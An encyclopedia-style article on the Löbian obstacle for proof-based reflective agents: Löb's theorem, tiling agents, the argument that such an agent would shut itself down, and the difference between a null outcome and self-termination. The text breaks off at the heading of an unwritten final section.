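# Self-Distrust in Reflective Agents and the Push Toward Self-Termination

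## Agents that act on proofs and cannot vouch for themselves (1955 to 2013)

In the theory of reflective agents, self-distrust occurs when an agent that can reason about its own workings fails to establish that its later decisions will be good. These idealised agents take an action only after proving, in a fixed formal system, that it leads to the right result. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff gave the problem its standard statement in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, which grew out of workshops at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. The problem stems from theorems about arithmetic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 and Martin Löb in 1955.

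The puzzle can be stated without formal logic. Suppose an agent can either keep operating or shut itself down permanently. Continuing would go well, but the agent cannot prove this, because the outcome depends on its future decisions, which it cannot prove will be good. It can prove that shutting down does no harm. If it acts only on what it can prove, it must shut down, even though continuing would have been better. A separate argument, also from 2013, holds that requiring proof really does push an agent this far. The agent's inability to prove that its future decisions will be good comes first, and it follows from Löb's theorem.

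### Provability, consistency and soundness

A formal system consists of a language, a list of axioms and rules of inference. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a machine can check it. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and the principle of induction. Gödel showed how to assign a number to every sentence and every proof. Claims about what PA proves then become claims about numbers, which the language of PA can express. For a sentence A, □A denotes the arithmetical sentence that expresses "there is a proof of A".

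A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1. It is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger property. For example, if PA is consistent, adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" produces a system that is consistent but not sound.

According to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, no consistent system capable of a certain amount of elementary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Provability is always relative to a system, and a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is consistent.

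The corresponding claim about soundness cannot be stated in one sentence of arithmetic, so logicians write it as a family of sentences called the soundness schema, □A → A ("if A is provable, then A"), with one instance for each sentence A. The mathematician Nik Weaver (2013) notes in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* that consistency is effectively a special case of the schema. Because PA refutes 0 = 1, the instance "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "0 = 1 is not provable". Gödel's theorem therefore implies that PA, if consistent, cannot prove this instance. The theorem does not by itself settle whether PA can prove the many other instances, including those for sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes.

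### Löb's theorem

The answer came from an apparently idle question. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that expresses its own provability. Gödel had used a sentence that expresses its own *un*provability, and there the reasoning forces the outcome: a consistent system cannot prove it. With Henkin's sentence nothing seems to force anything. If the sentence has a proof it is true, if it has none it is false, and neither case looks contradictory. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that the sentence is provable. He had first argued for that sentence alone, and a referee suggested the more general result that now carries his name:

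*If a system T, containing PA, proves □P → P, then T proves P.*

Henkin's sentence H is equivalent to □H, so T trivially proves □H → H, and by the theorem it proves H.

The proof uses three facts about provability. First, if T proves A, then T proves □A. Second, T proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B. Third, T proves □A → □□A, meaning that whatever is provable is provably provable. The proof also needs a self-referential sentence L, constructed using Gödel numbering, such that T proves L is equivalent to "□L → P". Now suppose that T proves □P → P.

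1. By the construction of L, T proves L → (□L → P).
2. T therefore proves □(L → (□L → P)), by the first fact.
3. Two uses of the second fact give □L → (□□L → □P).
4. The third fact gives □L → □□L, and with the previous line this yields □L → □P.
5. The supposition □P → P turns this into □L → P.
6. But "□L → P" is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
7. By the first fact again T proves □L, and from □L and line 5 it proves P.

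The proof first uses the supposition at line 5. Until then, P can be any sentence, true or false. Löb added a version in ordinary language, in which B is the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A". If B is true, then A is true. This conditional is B itself, so B is true, and therefore A is true. Since A was arbitrary, every sentence is true. He remarked that the paradox does not use the word "not". The same construction is harmless in arithmetic because provability replaces truth, but as a result T cannot in general infer P from □P.

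Gödel's theorem follows as the case where P is 0 = 1. A system that proved its own consistency would prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

The result is strange to a reader who has no doubts about arithmetic. Every sentence that PA proves is true of the natural numbers, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains that PA proves the formal version of "if PA proves S, then S is true" only in the trivial case where it already proves S. The theorem limits what PA can prove about itself, but it is not evidence that PA is unreliable. Someone who reasons in a stronger system can prove the remaining cases.

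### The missing step between parent and offspring

A proof-based agent reasons in T and obeys a single rule: do b only if T proves b → G. Here b → G means "if the agent does b, then the goal G comes about".

No working machine decides everything in this way, but the idealisation is useful. Sevilla Molina (2016), in *Löbstacle*, a short encyclopedia entry on the problem, argues for such an agent because people can follow its reasoning and impose formal constraints on it, as they cannot with a black box. Logic also ought to be the easy case for trust, since it involves no noisy sensors or probabilities. If a parent builds an offspring with exactly its own axioms and standards of proof, one would expect the parent to rely on the offspring at least as far as it relies on itself.

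Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that it cannot. Suppose the parent considers building an offspring that reasons in T and obeys the same rule. Building the offspring is itself an action, so the parent needs a proof that doing so leads to G. The reasoning should go as follows.

1. The parent reads the offspring's design and proves that the offspring does an action c only if it has found a proof in T of c → G. From "the offspring does c" the parent can therefore infer □(c → G).
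2. What the parent needs is c → G itself, without the box, for whichever action c the offspring picks. Given that, the offspring's doing c brings about G.
3. To get from □(c → G) to c → G, the parent needs the implication □(c → G) → (c → G). This is an instance of the soundness schema for T.
4. By Löb's theorem T proves this instance only if T already proves c → G.

The inference fails at the third line. The parent knows that its offspring will act only on valid proofs in T, but it cannot conclude that what those proofs establish is true. It can conclude that a particular action will succeed only if T proves this directly, and in that case the parent could have found the proof and done the work without an offspring. The formal version in the paper also lets the offspring do nothing, which counts as acceptable, but the inference fails at the same step.

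Giving the parent the schema as extra axioms about its own reasoning would be worse than leaving it paralyzed, because it could then prove that any action reaches the goal. If the enlarged system proved □(c → G) → (c → G) for every c, where □ means provability in that same enlarged system, then by Löb's theorem it would prove c → G for every c. The rule would then permit every action, including disastrous ones.

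Another reply, that the parent need only check that the offspring follows the right rule, does not solve the problem, because the first line of the argument already includes that check. A parent whose own rule mentions G must also show that the offspring's obedience leads to G, which is the missing implication. To accept obedience alone, the parent would need a different rule.

Weaver considered a machine M that may perform a certain action once it has verified a certain sentence A. M builds an assistant that reasons in the same system and reports that it has proved A. M can then conclude that A is provable, but it may not act until it has fetched the proof and checked it line by line, even though it can already infer that the check will succeed. The obvious alternative, which Weaver examined, is a rule under which a proof that A is provable (□A) permits whatever a proof of A permits. Under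 this rule, M could act on the assistant's report without checking the proof.

The widened licence fails in other cases. If M proves "A or □A", either half would permit the action, but the licence requires a proof of one half, and M has proved neither. Weaver credits this example to Cameron Freer. Nor can M simply ignore the provability operators in every sentence, because erasing them can turn a theorem into a falsehood. PA proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it is inconsistent. Removing the reference to proof leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which means that PA is inconsistent. The widened licence repairs only single cases. For the general case, Weaver went on to propose a separate notion of assertibility, one of several repairs that followed the 2013 paper.

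### Why the parent may not simply look ahead

The argument depends on the parent not knowing which action its offspring will take. If it knew, it could look for a proof that this one action leads to G, and it would not need the soundness schema. One could therefore ask why the parent does not simulate the offspring to see what it does and check the result.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rule this out with what they call the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. It holds that an agent should be able to approve a successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do. A programmer who could foresee every move of a chess program would play as well as the program does, and would have little reason to write it. Similarly, a parent agent that can work out every decision of its offspring has built nothing cleverer than itself. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced *Vingean Reflection*,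 a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares about how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent, and that it would therefore be least able to simulate.

The formal version of the principle restricts how the parent may reason about its offspring's actions. The parent may prove statements about all of them, for example that the offspring's motors move only after a proof-checker has accepted a proof, but it may not name a particular action in advance and reason from that. It therefore needs the soundness schema for a whole range of sentences at once, and the trivial instances that Löb's theorem allows are of no use.

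Weaver describes a situation where the restriction is purely practical. M may have a short proof that a proof of A exists, and even an algorithm that provably writes it out, while the proof itself is astronomically long. M then knows that it could prove A but cannot act on that knowledge, because running the algorithm is computationally infeasible. The example involves no second machine, so M is failing to rely on its own reasoning.

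### Weaker and weaker successors

A proof-based agent can still approve some offspring. Let T₁ be T plus the soundness schema *for T*. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because the added axioms concern proofs in T, not proofs in T₁. If the parent reasons in T₁ and its offspring reasons in T, the parent can take the step that failed above and infer c → G from "the offspring has a proof in T of c → G". The parent can therefore approve the offspring, but the offspring reasons in a weaker system. The Löbian obstacle is the difficulty that a proof-based agent can certify only successors weaker than itself.

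Sevilla Molina reaches the same conclusion by considering consistency. Suppose an agent D1 considers adding axioms to its knowledge base to become a stronger reasoner, D2. A contradiction among the axioms would let D2 prove everything, so D1 first seeks a proof that D2 is consistent. Every theorem of D1 is also a theorem of D2, so D2's consistency implies D1's, and D1 can prove that implication. A proof that D2 is consistent would therefore give D1 a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. D1 seeks a weaker guarantee here than in the other version, only that D2 is consistent, but it cannot prove even that for any successor that keeps all of D1's axioms.

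One weaker successor might be tolerable, but each successor can only approve one weaker than itself. In a tower of systems, T₂ adds to T₁ the soundness schema for T₁, T₃ does the same for T₂, and so on. An agent in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor in T₉₉, which can approve one in T₉₈, and after a hundred generations no levels are left. Starting at an infinite level does not help. Logicians continue the tower with ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers, and the first infinite level, T_ω, contains all the finite ones. But an agent at T_ω must give its successor a definite lower level, which can only be Tₙ for a finite n, so only finitely many generations can follow. The same holds from any ordinal, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

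With each step down, the successor can also prove fewer theorems. The standard illustration is the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a hydra, represented as a branching tree, and the tree grows back copies of its branches. Whatever the player does, the hydra eventually dies. For each height, PA proves that hydras of that height die, but it does not prove that all hydras die. The system that adds the soundness schema for PA proves this easily, because PA proves that it has a proof for every height, and the schema turns this into the claim about every height. A parent that uses the stronger system can therefore solve a problem that the offspring it is allowed to build cannot.

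Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted the opposite pattern. They called a design *tiling* if an agent of that design approves the construction of very similar agents with the same goals, which approve further ones like themselves, so that the pattern repeats indefinitely, like tiles on a floor. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *tiling agents* gives the motivating question as how the original agent can trust that later ones will keep goals similar to its own. An agent at T₁₀₀ does not meet the tiling requirement, because the pattern stops after a hundred generations. The agents worth having also build successors at least slightly better than themselves, which a chain of ever weaker systems does not allow.

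### The later self as an offspring

The argument also applies when the offspring is not a separate machine. An agent that keeps running will make decisions tomorrow, so for the purposes of the proof, letting itself run is the same as building an offspring with the same code in the same place. *seeking collaborators*, a later project description on the Alignment Forum, says that predecessor and successor are usually the same agent at different times.

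The obstacle affects every plan with more than one step. Suppose an agent considers an action that succeeds only if the agent chooses well afterwards. It knows that it will later act only on proofs in T. To conclude that it will choose well, it needs the soundness schema for T, but it reasons in T, and a consistent T cannot prove that schema. Past proofs are much less of a problem. If the agent finds a note in its memory that it once proved A, it has □A but has not yet derived A, and it can look up the proof or search for it again. It cannot do this for a future decision, because it does not yet know which sentence its later self will prove.

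A philosopher might say that this only shows how poorly a fixed formal system models a rational mind. Weaver made a similar complaint in 2005 in a different debate, about predicativism, the view in the foundations of mathematics that sets have to be built up from things already in hand. For forty years the received opinion was that a predicativist can prove the well-ordering of every ordinal smaller than a certain one, Γ₀, and no further. Weaver, in *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*, objected to any attempt to draw an exact line around what a reasoner will accept. If we can show that a rational actor would accept every statement in some set, then the actor should be able to see this too, and should accept something beyond the set, such as the claim that the set is consistent. So the set did not contain everything the actor accepts.

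Weaver listed ways the objection might fail. The actor might be a finitist who does not recognise an infinite set of statements as legitimate, or the language might be unable to express consistency. Or the actor might see that each statement has a proof he would accept, yet still be unable to move from this to accepting them all. Weaver found it "difficult to imagine a plausible set of beliefs" that would block this step. The step looks especially small for Γ₀. An infinite sequence of ordinals approaches Γ₀ from below, and essentially the same argument leads from each one to the next, so someone who understands induction should be able to draw the conclusion for all of them at once.

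Yudkowsky and Herreshoff quoted the observation in shortened form, and their agent is just such a reasoner. It knows that anything its later self proves will have a proof in T. It accepts each proof in T that it examines, but it cannot conclude in advance that everything provable in T is true. They asked whether a cleverly designed system could at least prove that A(n) holds for all n whenever it proves that each instance A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is provable. Weaver's paper of December 2013 showed that no consistent system of the relevant kind can do this. Let A(n) be "n is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1". The system can prove that every instance is provable by considering two cases. If n is not the number of such a proof, the system can prove this by a finite calculation. If n is the number of such a proof, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). A system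 with the desired property would then prove that no n is the number of a proof of 0 = 1. It would thereby prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem shows a consistent system of this kind cannot do.

Weaver's two results support different conclusions, I think because a person differs from a fixed system. His actor of 2005 can add to his beliefs whenever he sees good reason, and a person who accepts PA normally goes on to accept that PA is consistent. A proof-based agent follows a rule that ties its actions to one system. If it moves to a larger system, the same gap appears there.

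A footnote in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper describes a hypothetical agent that panics at the sight of its own source code and repeatedly weakens its beliefs. The descending chain explains why it would keep doing so. The code shows an agent that acts on proofs in T, which the agent cannot certify from within T. It can certify a weaker system, so it retreats to one. Its code then shows an agent that acts on proofs in the weaker system, which cannot certify itself either. Nobody has found a mistake in the agent's reasoning at any point, and the system it began with may have been sound.

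Löb's theorem forces an agent to retreat to successively weaker proof systems only if the agent must also certify the reasoner it is about to become. An agent whose decision rule does not consider its later decisions can read its own code and continue as before. An agent that must certify its future reasoning but can also switch itself off can do that instead of retreating.

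## The argument that such an agent would stop itself (2013)

In June 2013 Yudkowsky announced the draft on tiling agents in a LessWrong post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. One reader, the programmer Wei Dai, replied that the Löbian obstacle affects even an agent that builds no offspring. He wrote that a proof-based agent cannot decide against immediate suicide, because it cannot prove that it will not later do something worse than nothing. Suppose that it will one day be able to blow up the Earth. It cannot prove that its own proof system is consistent, so it cannot prove that it will never find a proof that blowing up the Earth is the best available action.

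Wei Dai gave the argument in a few lines of a comment, without a formal model. A problem with two decisions and definite payoffs is enough to check the argument and identify its assumptions.

### A two-day problem

On day 1 the agent either stops for good, with a payoff of 0, or continues. If it continues, on day 2 it can do good (payoff 100), do nothing (payoff 0), or destroy everything (payoff −1,000,000). The agent knows these payoffs and its own design, and it reasons in PA on both days.

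The agent takes the option with the highest provable lower bound, which is the highest payoff in the table that PA proves the option will at least deliver. If several options tie, it takes the one it checks first, which on day 2 is destruction. The agent is idealised in that it can determine, for any sentence, whether PA proves it, which no computer program can do.

If PA is consistent, the agent does good on day 2. PA proves that doing good yields 100, and it does not prove that either other option yields more than its true payoff, so the three bounds are 100, 0 and −1,000,000. Continuing is therefore worth 100, and stopping is worth 0.

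The agent has to prove this on day 1, however, and it cannot.

1. Suppose that PA is inconsistent. It then proves every sentence, including "destruction pays at least 100". All three options have a bound of 100, and the agent destroys everything because it checks that option first.
2. Suppose instead that the agent destroys everything. Doing good has a bound of 100, so destruction can only have won by having a bound of 100 as well. PA therefore proves that destruction pays at least 100. PA also proves that destruction pays −1,000,000, so PA is inconsistent.
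3. Both steps use only elementary facts about proofs, and PA can carry them out. PA therefore proves that the agent destroys everything on day 2 if and only if PA is inconsistent.
4. A proof in PA that the agent will not destroy everything would then yield a proof in PA that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent PA has no such proof.

On day 1, PA proves that continuing yields either 100 or −1,000,000 but cannot prove that it won't be −1,000,000, so the provable lower bound for continuing is −1,000,000. The lower bound for stopping is 0, so the agent stops.

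The agent has found no sign of danger. PA does not prove that the agent will destroy anything, and if PA is consistent, the agent would in fact have done good by continuing. The argument also relies on less than the full obstacle between parent and offspring. Every payoff in the table can be calculated, so PA can refute any false claim about a payoff. A proof of PA's consistency would therefore be enough to justify continuing, without the soundness schema.

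The answer is the same under the tiling paper's rule, which requires a proof of b → G, even though a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. Suppose the agent destroys everything exactly when PA proves "if the agent destroys everything, the payoff is at least 100". PA proves that destruction pays −1,000,000, so this conditional is equivalent in PA to "the agent does not destroy everything". The agent therefore destroys everything exactly when PA proves that it will not. This makes the sentence "the agent does not destroy everything" equivalent to its own unprovability, like Gödel's 1931 sentence. If PA is consistent, the sentence is true and PA cannot prove it.

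### Ten dollars to stop

Paul Christiano, who had helped refine the tiling results at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, gave a shorter example in the same discussion. When someone asked for a concrete case in which the obstacle would cause an agent to make a mistake, he named the opportunity to kill yourself in exchange for $10.

In the two-day problem, stopping now yields 10 instead of 0. The lower bound on the value of continuing is still −1,000,000, so the agent stops and gets 10, giving up the 100 it would have gotten by continuing.

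With the bribe, the argument no longer requires a possible catastrophe. Suppose the agent can only do good or do nothing on day 2, and it checks doing nothing first. If PA is inconsistent, both options have a bound of 100, and the agent does nothing. PA can therefore prove that continuing yields at least 0, but a proof that it yields more than 0 would again prove PA consistent. The agent therefore still takes the $10 to stop, and would take even one cent, although its worst later mistake would be a wasted day. Without the bribe, stopping and continuing tie at 0, so Wei Dai's version requires the destructive option to break the tie.

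### What the argument assumes

Besides the catastrophe, the two-day argument assumes that the agent checks the destructive option first, can stop for a payoff it knows, and acts only on guarantees.

The order of checking matters more than one would expect, because it decides what the agent would do if PA were inconsistent.

| Option checked first on day 2 | Choice if PA is consistent | Choice if PA is inconsistent | Provable lower bound of continuing | Day 1, stopping pays 0 | Day 1, stopping pays 10 |
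|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy everything | Good | Destroy | −1,000,000 | Stop | Stop |
| Do nothing | Good | Nothing | 0 | Tie | Stop |
| Do good | Good | Good | 100 | Continue | Continue |

In the last row, PA proves that the agent will do good whether or not PA is consistent, so the agent can certify its later decision without certifying its proof system. An agent can avoid the problem in a related way if it goes through proofs from shortest to longest and acts on the first one that shows an action yields 100. The legitimate proof for doing good is short, and PA can check the finitely many shorter strings of symbols and confirm that none of them is a proof in favour of destruction.

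Both escapes require the agent to know on day 1 which option will be the good one. Suppose that day 2 offers two buttons, one that does good and one that destroys everything, and the agent learns only then which is which. It checks the left button first. On day 1 it has to allow for the left button being the destructive one, and in that case a guarantee again requires the consistency of PA. Searching for the shortest proofs first helps only if the good option has a short enough proof. If PA were inconsistent, there would be a contradiction of some fixed length, and in any problem where the proof for the good option was longer than that, the agent could find a proof for the destructive option first. A guarantee that covers arbitrarily hard problems therefore requires the consistency of PA.

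The stopping option matters because its payoff is certain. If the agent has no way to stop, it continues because it has no other option. Waiting for a day while still running does not help, because the agent would still have its later decisions to make, so the lower bound on the payoff of waiting is also −1,000,000. Stopping also loses its guaranteed payoff if the agent cannot prove that the switch will end its operation. The agent stops only when the payoff it can prove for stopping exceeds the worst payoff it cannot rule out if it keeps running.

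The argument depends mostly on the demand for a guarantee. Suppose an agent instead rejects an option only if it can prove that another is better. PA does not prove its own inconsistency, assuming that it proves no false statements about calculations, so the agent cannot prove that continuing is worse than stopping and is allowed to continue. But the same rule allows any gamble that the agent cannot prove will turn out badly, which makes it a poor rule for an agent that could destroy everything.

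The agent could also reason on day 1 in a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It could then prove that its later self, reasoning in PA, will do good. This approach again produces a descending chain of ever weaker successors and has the same limit.

The agent's remaining option is to weigh the chances. If p is the probability that PA is inconsistent, continuing is worth 100(1 − p) − 1,000,000p on average, which is positive whenever p is below 1 in 10,001. Few logicians would put p anywhere near that high. An agent that could reason this way about its own proofs would continue.

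Wei Dai himself thought that the problem came from making decisions based purely on proofs and had little to do with self-modification. The two-day problem gives his view some limited support, since the agent never modifies itself and the difficulty disappears once it is willing to act on good odds without proof.

Christiano replied that probabilities seem to remove the old obstructions but leave a series of hard problems. He and others had proved that a system of probabilities can be almost accurate about its own values, but they had no example of a system that was also certain of this accuracy. He later told another reader that probabilities soften the impossibility proofs, but that possibility proofs were still missing. An outside observer can write p for the chance that PA is inconsistent, but it is harder to design a reasoner that assigns such chances to its own later conclusions and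 can justify acting on them.

Wei Dai was not persuaded that this was the place to start. Mathematicians think some unproved statements are more likely to be true than others, and he doubted that anyone could state the problem of probabilistic self-trust correctly without first knowing which principles justify these judgments. He wanted a module for mathematical intuition that, given a description of a copy of itself with more time or memory, would judge that the copy's beliefs were probably better than its own. An agent with such a module could conclude that further thinking is generally a good idea, a conclusion the two-day agent fails to reach.

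### Proofs of limited length

No real machine can search through all proofs, so suppose that on day 2 the agent considers only proofs of at most n symbols, where n is large enough to include the short proof that doing good yields 100. It will then destroy everything only if PA proves a contradiction within roughly n symbols. Let Con(n) be the statement "PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most n symbols". To continue safely, the agent needs only Con(n), not the consistency of PA as a whole.

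As in Weaver's example, a consistent PA can then prove each particular case by a finite check, and the agent does not need a proof that covers every n at once. The remaining problem is the amount of computation. With an alphabet of 20 symbols and a limit of 1,000 symbols, there are more than 10¹³⁰⁰ strings to check.

In the 1980s the Czech logician Pavel Pudlák showed that PA has a much shorter proof of Con(n), whose length is at most some fixed power of n. A proof with at most n symbols contains only formulas with at most n symbols. PA cannot define truth for all of its own formulas, but for each n it can define truth for formulas up to that length. It can then prove that the axioms up to that length are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth. Every line of a proof with at most n symbols is therefore true, so none can be 0 = 1, and there is no need to check the strings one by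 one. Such a proof also satisfies the ban on looking ahead, because it covers every decision the later self might make within its limit without simulating any of them.

Pudlák also proved that, for some fixed ε > 0 and all large n, every proof of Con(n) in PA has at least n^ε symbols.

An agent can therefore certify its later self and continue if its limit on day 1 is sufficiently larger than its limit on day 2. If the limits are equal, these two bounds do not determine whether it can, because the known proof may be too long and the lower bound is too weak to rule out a shorter one. If the limit on day 2 is so much larger than on day 1 that n^ε exceeds what the agent can write down, the agent cannot certify its later self and stops.

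Over many days, the proof-length limits required become very large. Each day's agent must certify the next, or it will stop when its turn comes. Suppose, for illustration, that the proof of Con(n) has n² symbols and that the agent has a limit of 1,000 symbols on the fifth day. It then needs a limit of about a million on the fourth day, 10¹² on the third, 10²⁴ on the second and 10⁴⁸ on the first. This is another descending chain, with proof lengths in place of axioms, but an agent that learns and acquires faster hardware would want its limits to rise over time.

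### The dispute over whether it matters

A problem this basic would affect ordinary planning, so Wei Dai asked why Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had framed it as a problem about self-modification. He argued that an agent with this problem cannot make even the simplest plan, because it cannot predict that its future selves will not do something crazy. Another participant gave the example of gathering information. A sophisticated agent should look for evidence because it expects to make better decisions with it, but an agent with no confidence in its later decisions lacks that reason. Wei Dai inferred that anyone who built a capable machine would have to solve the planning problem somehow, and he asked why that solution would not also cover self-modification.

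Benja Fallenstein answered that evolution had to produce creatures that could plan, but did not have to make their self-prediction extremely reliable. A machine that rewrote itself millions of times would need far more reliable self-prediction. If each rewrite carried its own small risk of ruining the machine, self-trust only as reliable as a human's would almost certainly fail at some point.

Wei Dai used this as an objection to the research programme. If humans have no solution but can still build a machine that has one and shares their values, then an intelligence without a solution can produce one with it. Dai therefore asked why the problem could not be left to the first machine. Fallenstein thought this would probably save nothing, because the machine would need as many years as its designers unless it was much better at design than they were. In the meantime, they could not let it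 use mathematical logic in a straightforward way to reason about its successors, which would rule out many of the most natural designs.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that natural and cultural evolution had produced humans, who do not get stuck on Löbian problems, so he expected the ordinary development of AI to avoid them too, without special precautions. He also wondered whether the obstacle arises for any change less drastic than replacing one's basic standards of reasoning. A machine does not obviously need to verify its own logic in order to build better arms or a faster computer.

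Christiano thought that this understated the problem, and referred him to Wei Dai's argument. The question was when an agent can believe that its own operation will lead to good outcomes, and a reasonably sane agent needs that belief for nearly everything it does. The offer of $10 involves no change to anyone's standards of reasoning. Christiano compared the objection about evolution to arguing against inventing formal logic because people already reasoned well without it. Beckstead did not accept the comparison. He replied that the human example gave him reason to expect machines to overcome the obstacle, but no reason to expect them to do it by the same means, so it was not an argument against formal work. He claimed that either the problem would never need a solution or the people building AI would solve it in the normal course of their work.

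Wei Dai and Christiano can both be right. People who refuse to kill themselves for $10 show that an agent can go on living without a proof of its own reliability, which supports Wei Dai's diagnosis. But Christiano wanted a theory of what entitles them to rely on their later judgement, and their example does not provide one.

Yudkowsky defended the interest in proof by pointing to the number of changes an agent might make to itself. He wrote that human beings do not make billions of successive changes to themselves, so their example cannot show that human-quality reasoning would survive so many. If each of a billion changes had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, the chance of getting through all of them would be about 37 per cent. But if the axioms are true, everything that follows from them is true, so a long series of proofs is as safe as a short one.

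A participant pointed out that the risks could instead shrink from step to step. If they were 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, the total would stay below 2 per cent. Someone else asked what would make them shrink. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, suggested a statistical guarantee in which every step towards failure is balanced by a step away from it, so that the chance of ever failing has a fixed limit. Fallenstein worked out the mathematics and concluded that the guarantee mostly restated the goal, since it did not explain how to build a machine with this property. Steinhardt thought the restatement was still valuable because it suggested rules for action, such as taking a risk only if the machine expected to learn enough to reduce later risks.

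Yudkowsky presented the Löbian obstacle as a precise statement of one thing that goes wrong when standard methods are applied to a self-referring agent, so that people could begin to analyse and repair it. He did not claim that it would stop anyone from building AI, or that the paper described a realistic machine. He told Beckstead that the problem was not something "carved upon the tombstones of worlds", although he expected failures of self-reference in general to deserve that description. In his post he compared the work to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. Such a description is far from a working chess program, but someone who cannot give it does not yet understand the game. Christiano, who described his own views as somewhat less extreme, said that nobody expected the world to end because machines failed on this one point.

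Jonah Sinick, a mathematician, objected that the comparison takes for granted that the formal agent resembles the machines people will eventually build. He argued that there are so many possible designs that safety work on any one of them is unlikely to apply to the AI that people actually build. He expected the first general AI to consist of many interacting modules, as he believed the human mind does. Yudkowsky answered that ideas in computer science regularly carry over from one design to another, so researchers can do useful work without first guessing the right design.

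MIRI later conceded part of Sinick's premise. In a 2016 reply published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, a MIRI researcher wrote that practical advanced AI systems will almost certainly not be logic-based. The researcher's reason for using logic was that any general intelligence will have to manage uncertainty about conclusions it lacks the resources to deduce.

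## How a permitted null outcome differs from self-termination

The agent in the two-day problem stops because it can prove that stopping does no harm. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper lets an agent settle for the null outcome, ∅, in which it does not reach the goal G but nothing important has changed. They added this outcome for reasons unrelated to switching agents off, though it seems to invite the same choice.

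### Why the paper allows ∅

A parent that wants to prove that its offspring will reach G faces two difficulties. Because of the Löbian obstacle, the parent cannot show that everything the offspring proves is true. The offspring may also prove nothing. It acts only on proofs, and the proof it needs may not exist or may take too long to find. To rule this out, the parent would have to show in advance that the search will succeed, which it normally cannot do for a problem hard enough to be worth delegating.

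Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore relaxed the criterion from "leads to G" to "leads to ∅ or G". The offspring may take an action c only if it has proved c → (∅ ∨ G), where ∨ means "or". The parent must also prove that the result is ∅ if the offspring never acts. The parent can then reason by cases, according to whether the offspring acts.

1. Suppose the offspring does some action c. It has then proved c → (∅ ∨ G). If what it has proved is true, the outcome is ∅ or G.
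2. Suppose the offspring never acts. The outcome is then ∅.
3. Either way the outcome is ∅ or G, so the parent may build the offspring.

Adding ∅ resolves line 2, but line 1 still depends on the condition "if what it has proved is true", which the parent still cannot prove. The null outcome protects the parent against an offspring that proves too little. It does not address the Löbian obstacle, which concerns an offspring that might prove something false.

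Suppose an agent can write a number in each of two memory cells, called registers. It earns $20 if the numbers have a sum of 8 and a product of 12, earns $0 if the registers are untouched, and loses $1,000 otherwise. G is the state in which the registers hold 2 and 6, and ∅ is the state in which they are untouched. Writing 3 and 5 would lose $1,000, because the sum is right but the product is 15. An offspring that runs out of time leaves the registers untouched and loses nothing, so the relaxed criterion allows the parent to build one that may fail to find the answer.

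With these payoffs, an agent that has no proof usually does best to leave the registers alone. Writing a guess that is right with probability q is worth 20q − 1,000(1 − q) dollars on average, which is positive only if q is above about 98 per cent. Some versions of the problem have no answer. If the product had to be 20 instead of 12, no two real numbers would meet both conditions, and $0 would be the best available result. A parent using "leads to G" could never build an offspring to look into a problem that might have no answer.

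### Four ways of doing nothing

The null outcome, ∅, is a state of the world, and an agent can be busy and still end in it. For example, the agent might test a million pairs of numbers in its own memory and never write to the registers. An agent that does nothing may fail to end in ∅ if another program writes to the registers.

An agent also needs a default for when its proof search ends without a result. Because the agent then has no proof to act on, the builder has to choose the default in advance and check that it leads to ∅. A badly built machine might write 1 in both registers whenever it ran out of time, and each failed search would then cost $1,000.

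An agent takes a null action when it does nothing at one step but keeps running. An observer could not tell this from a harmless default, but the agent may choose it for a reason, such as waiting for more information. Self-termination is also a choice, and it too leaves the registers unchanged on the day the agent makes it. Unlike a null action, it prevents the agent from making any more decisions.

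Suppose the register problem lasts two days and the agent learns the required sum and product only on the morning of day 2. If it does nothing on day 1, it can prove that the registers will be untouched that evening. But the payoff depends on their state at the end of day 2, and its later self will act before then. If the agent's formal system T were inconsistent, the later self could find a proof that 3 and 5 are the right numbers even if they aren't. The agent therefore can't prove on day 1 that waiting leads to ∅ or G, because it doesn't trust its later self.

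Waiting longer does not help. An agent that did nothing every day for a hundred days would end in ∅, but it could prove this only on the last day, when it had no later decisions left. On each of the other ninety-nine days, the next day's self could still write the wrong numbers.

Self-termination guarantees that the registers will stay untouched because it removes the agent's later choices, but an agent can give up those choices without switching itself off. It could permanently cut the only wire that connects it to the registers and go on thinking, or replace its own code with a program that never writes anything. If it can prove that either change is permanent, it can prove that the registers will stay untouched. A designer who disabled the off switch to keep such an agent working would therefore also have to find and block every other action with the same effect.

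When an agent obeys a shutdown command, a person has decided that it should stop, whereas an agent that terminates itself out of self-distrust has received no command and is following its own decision rule.

### What each criterion licenses

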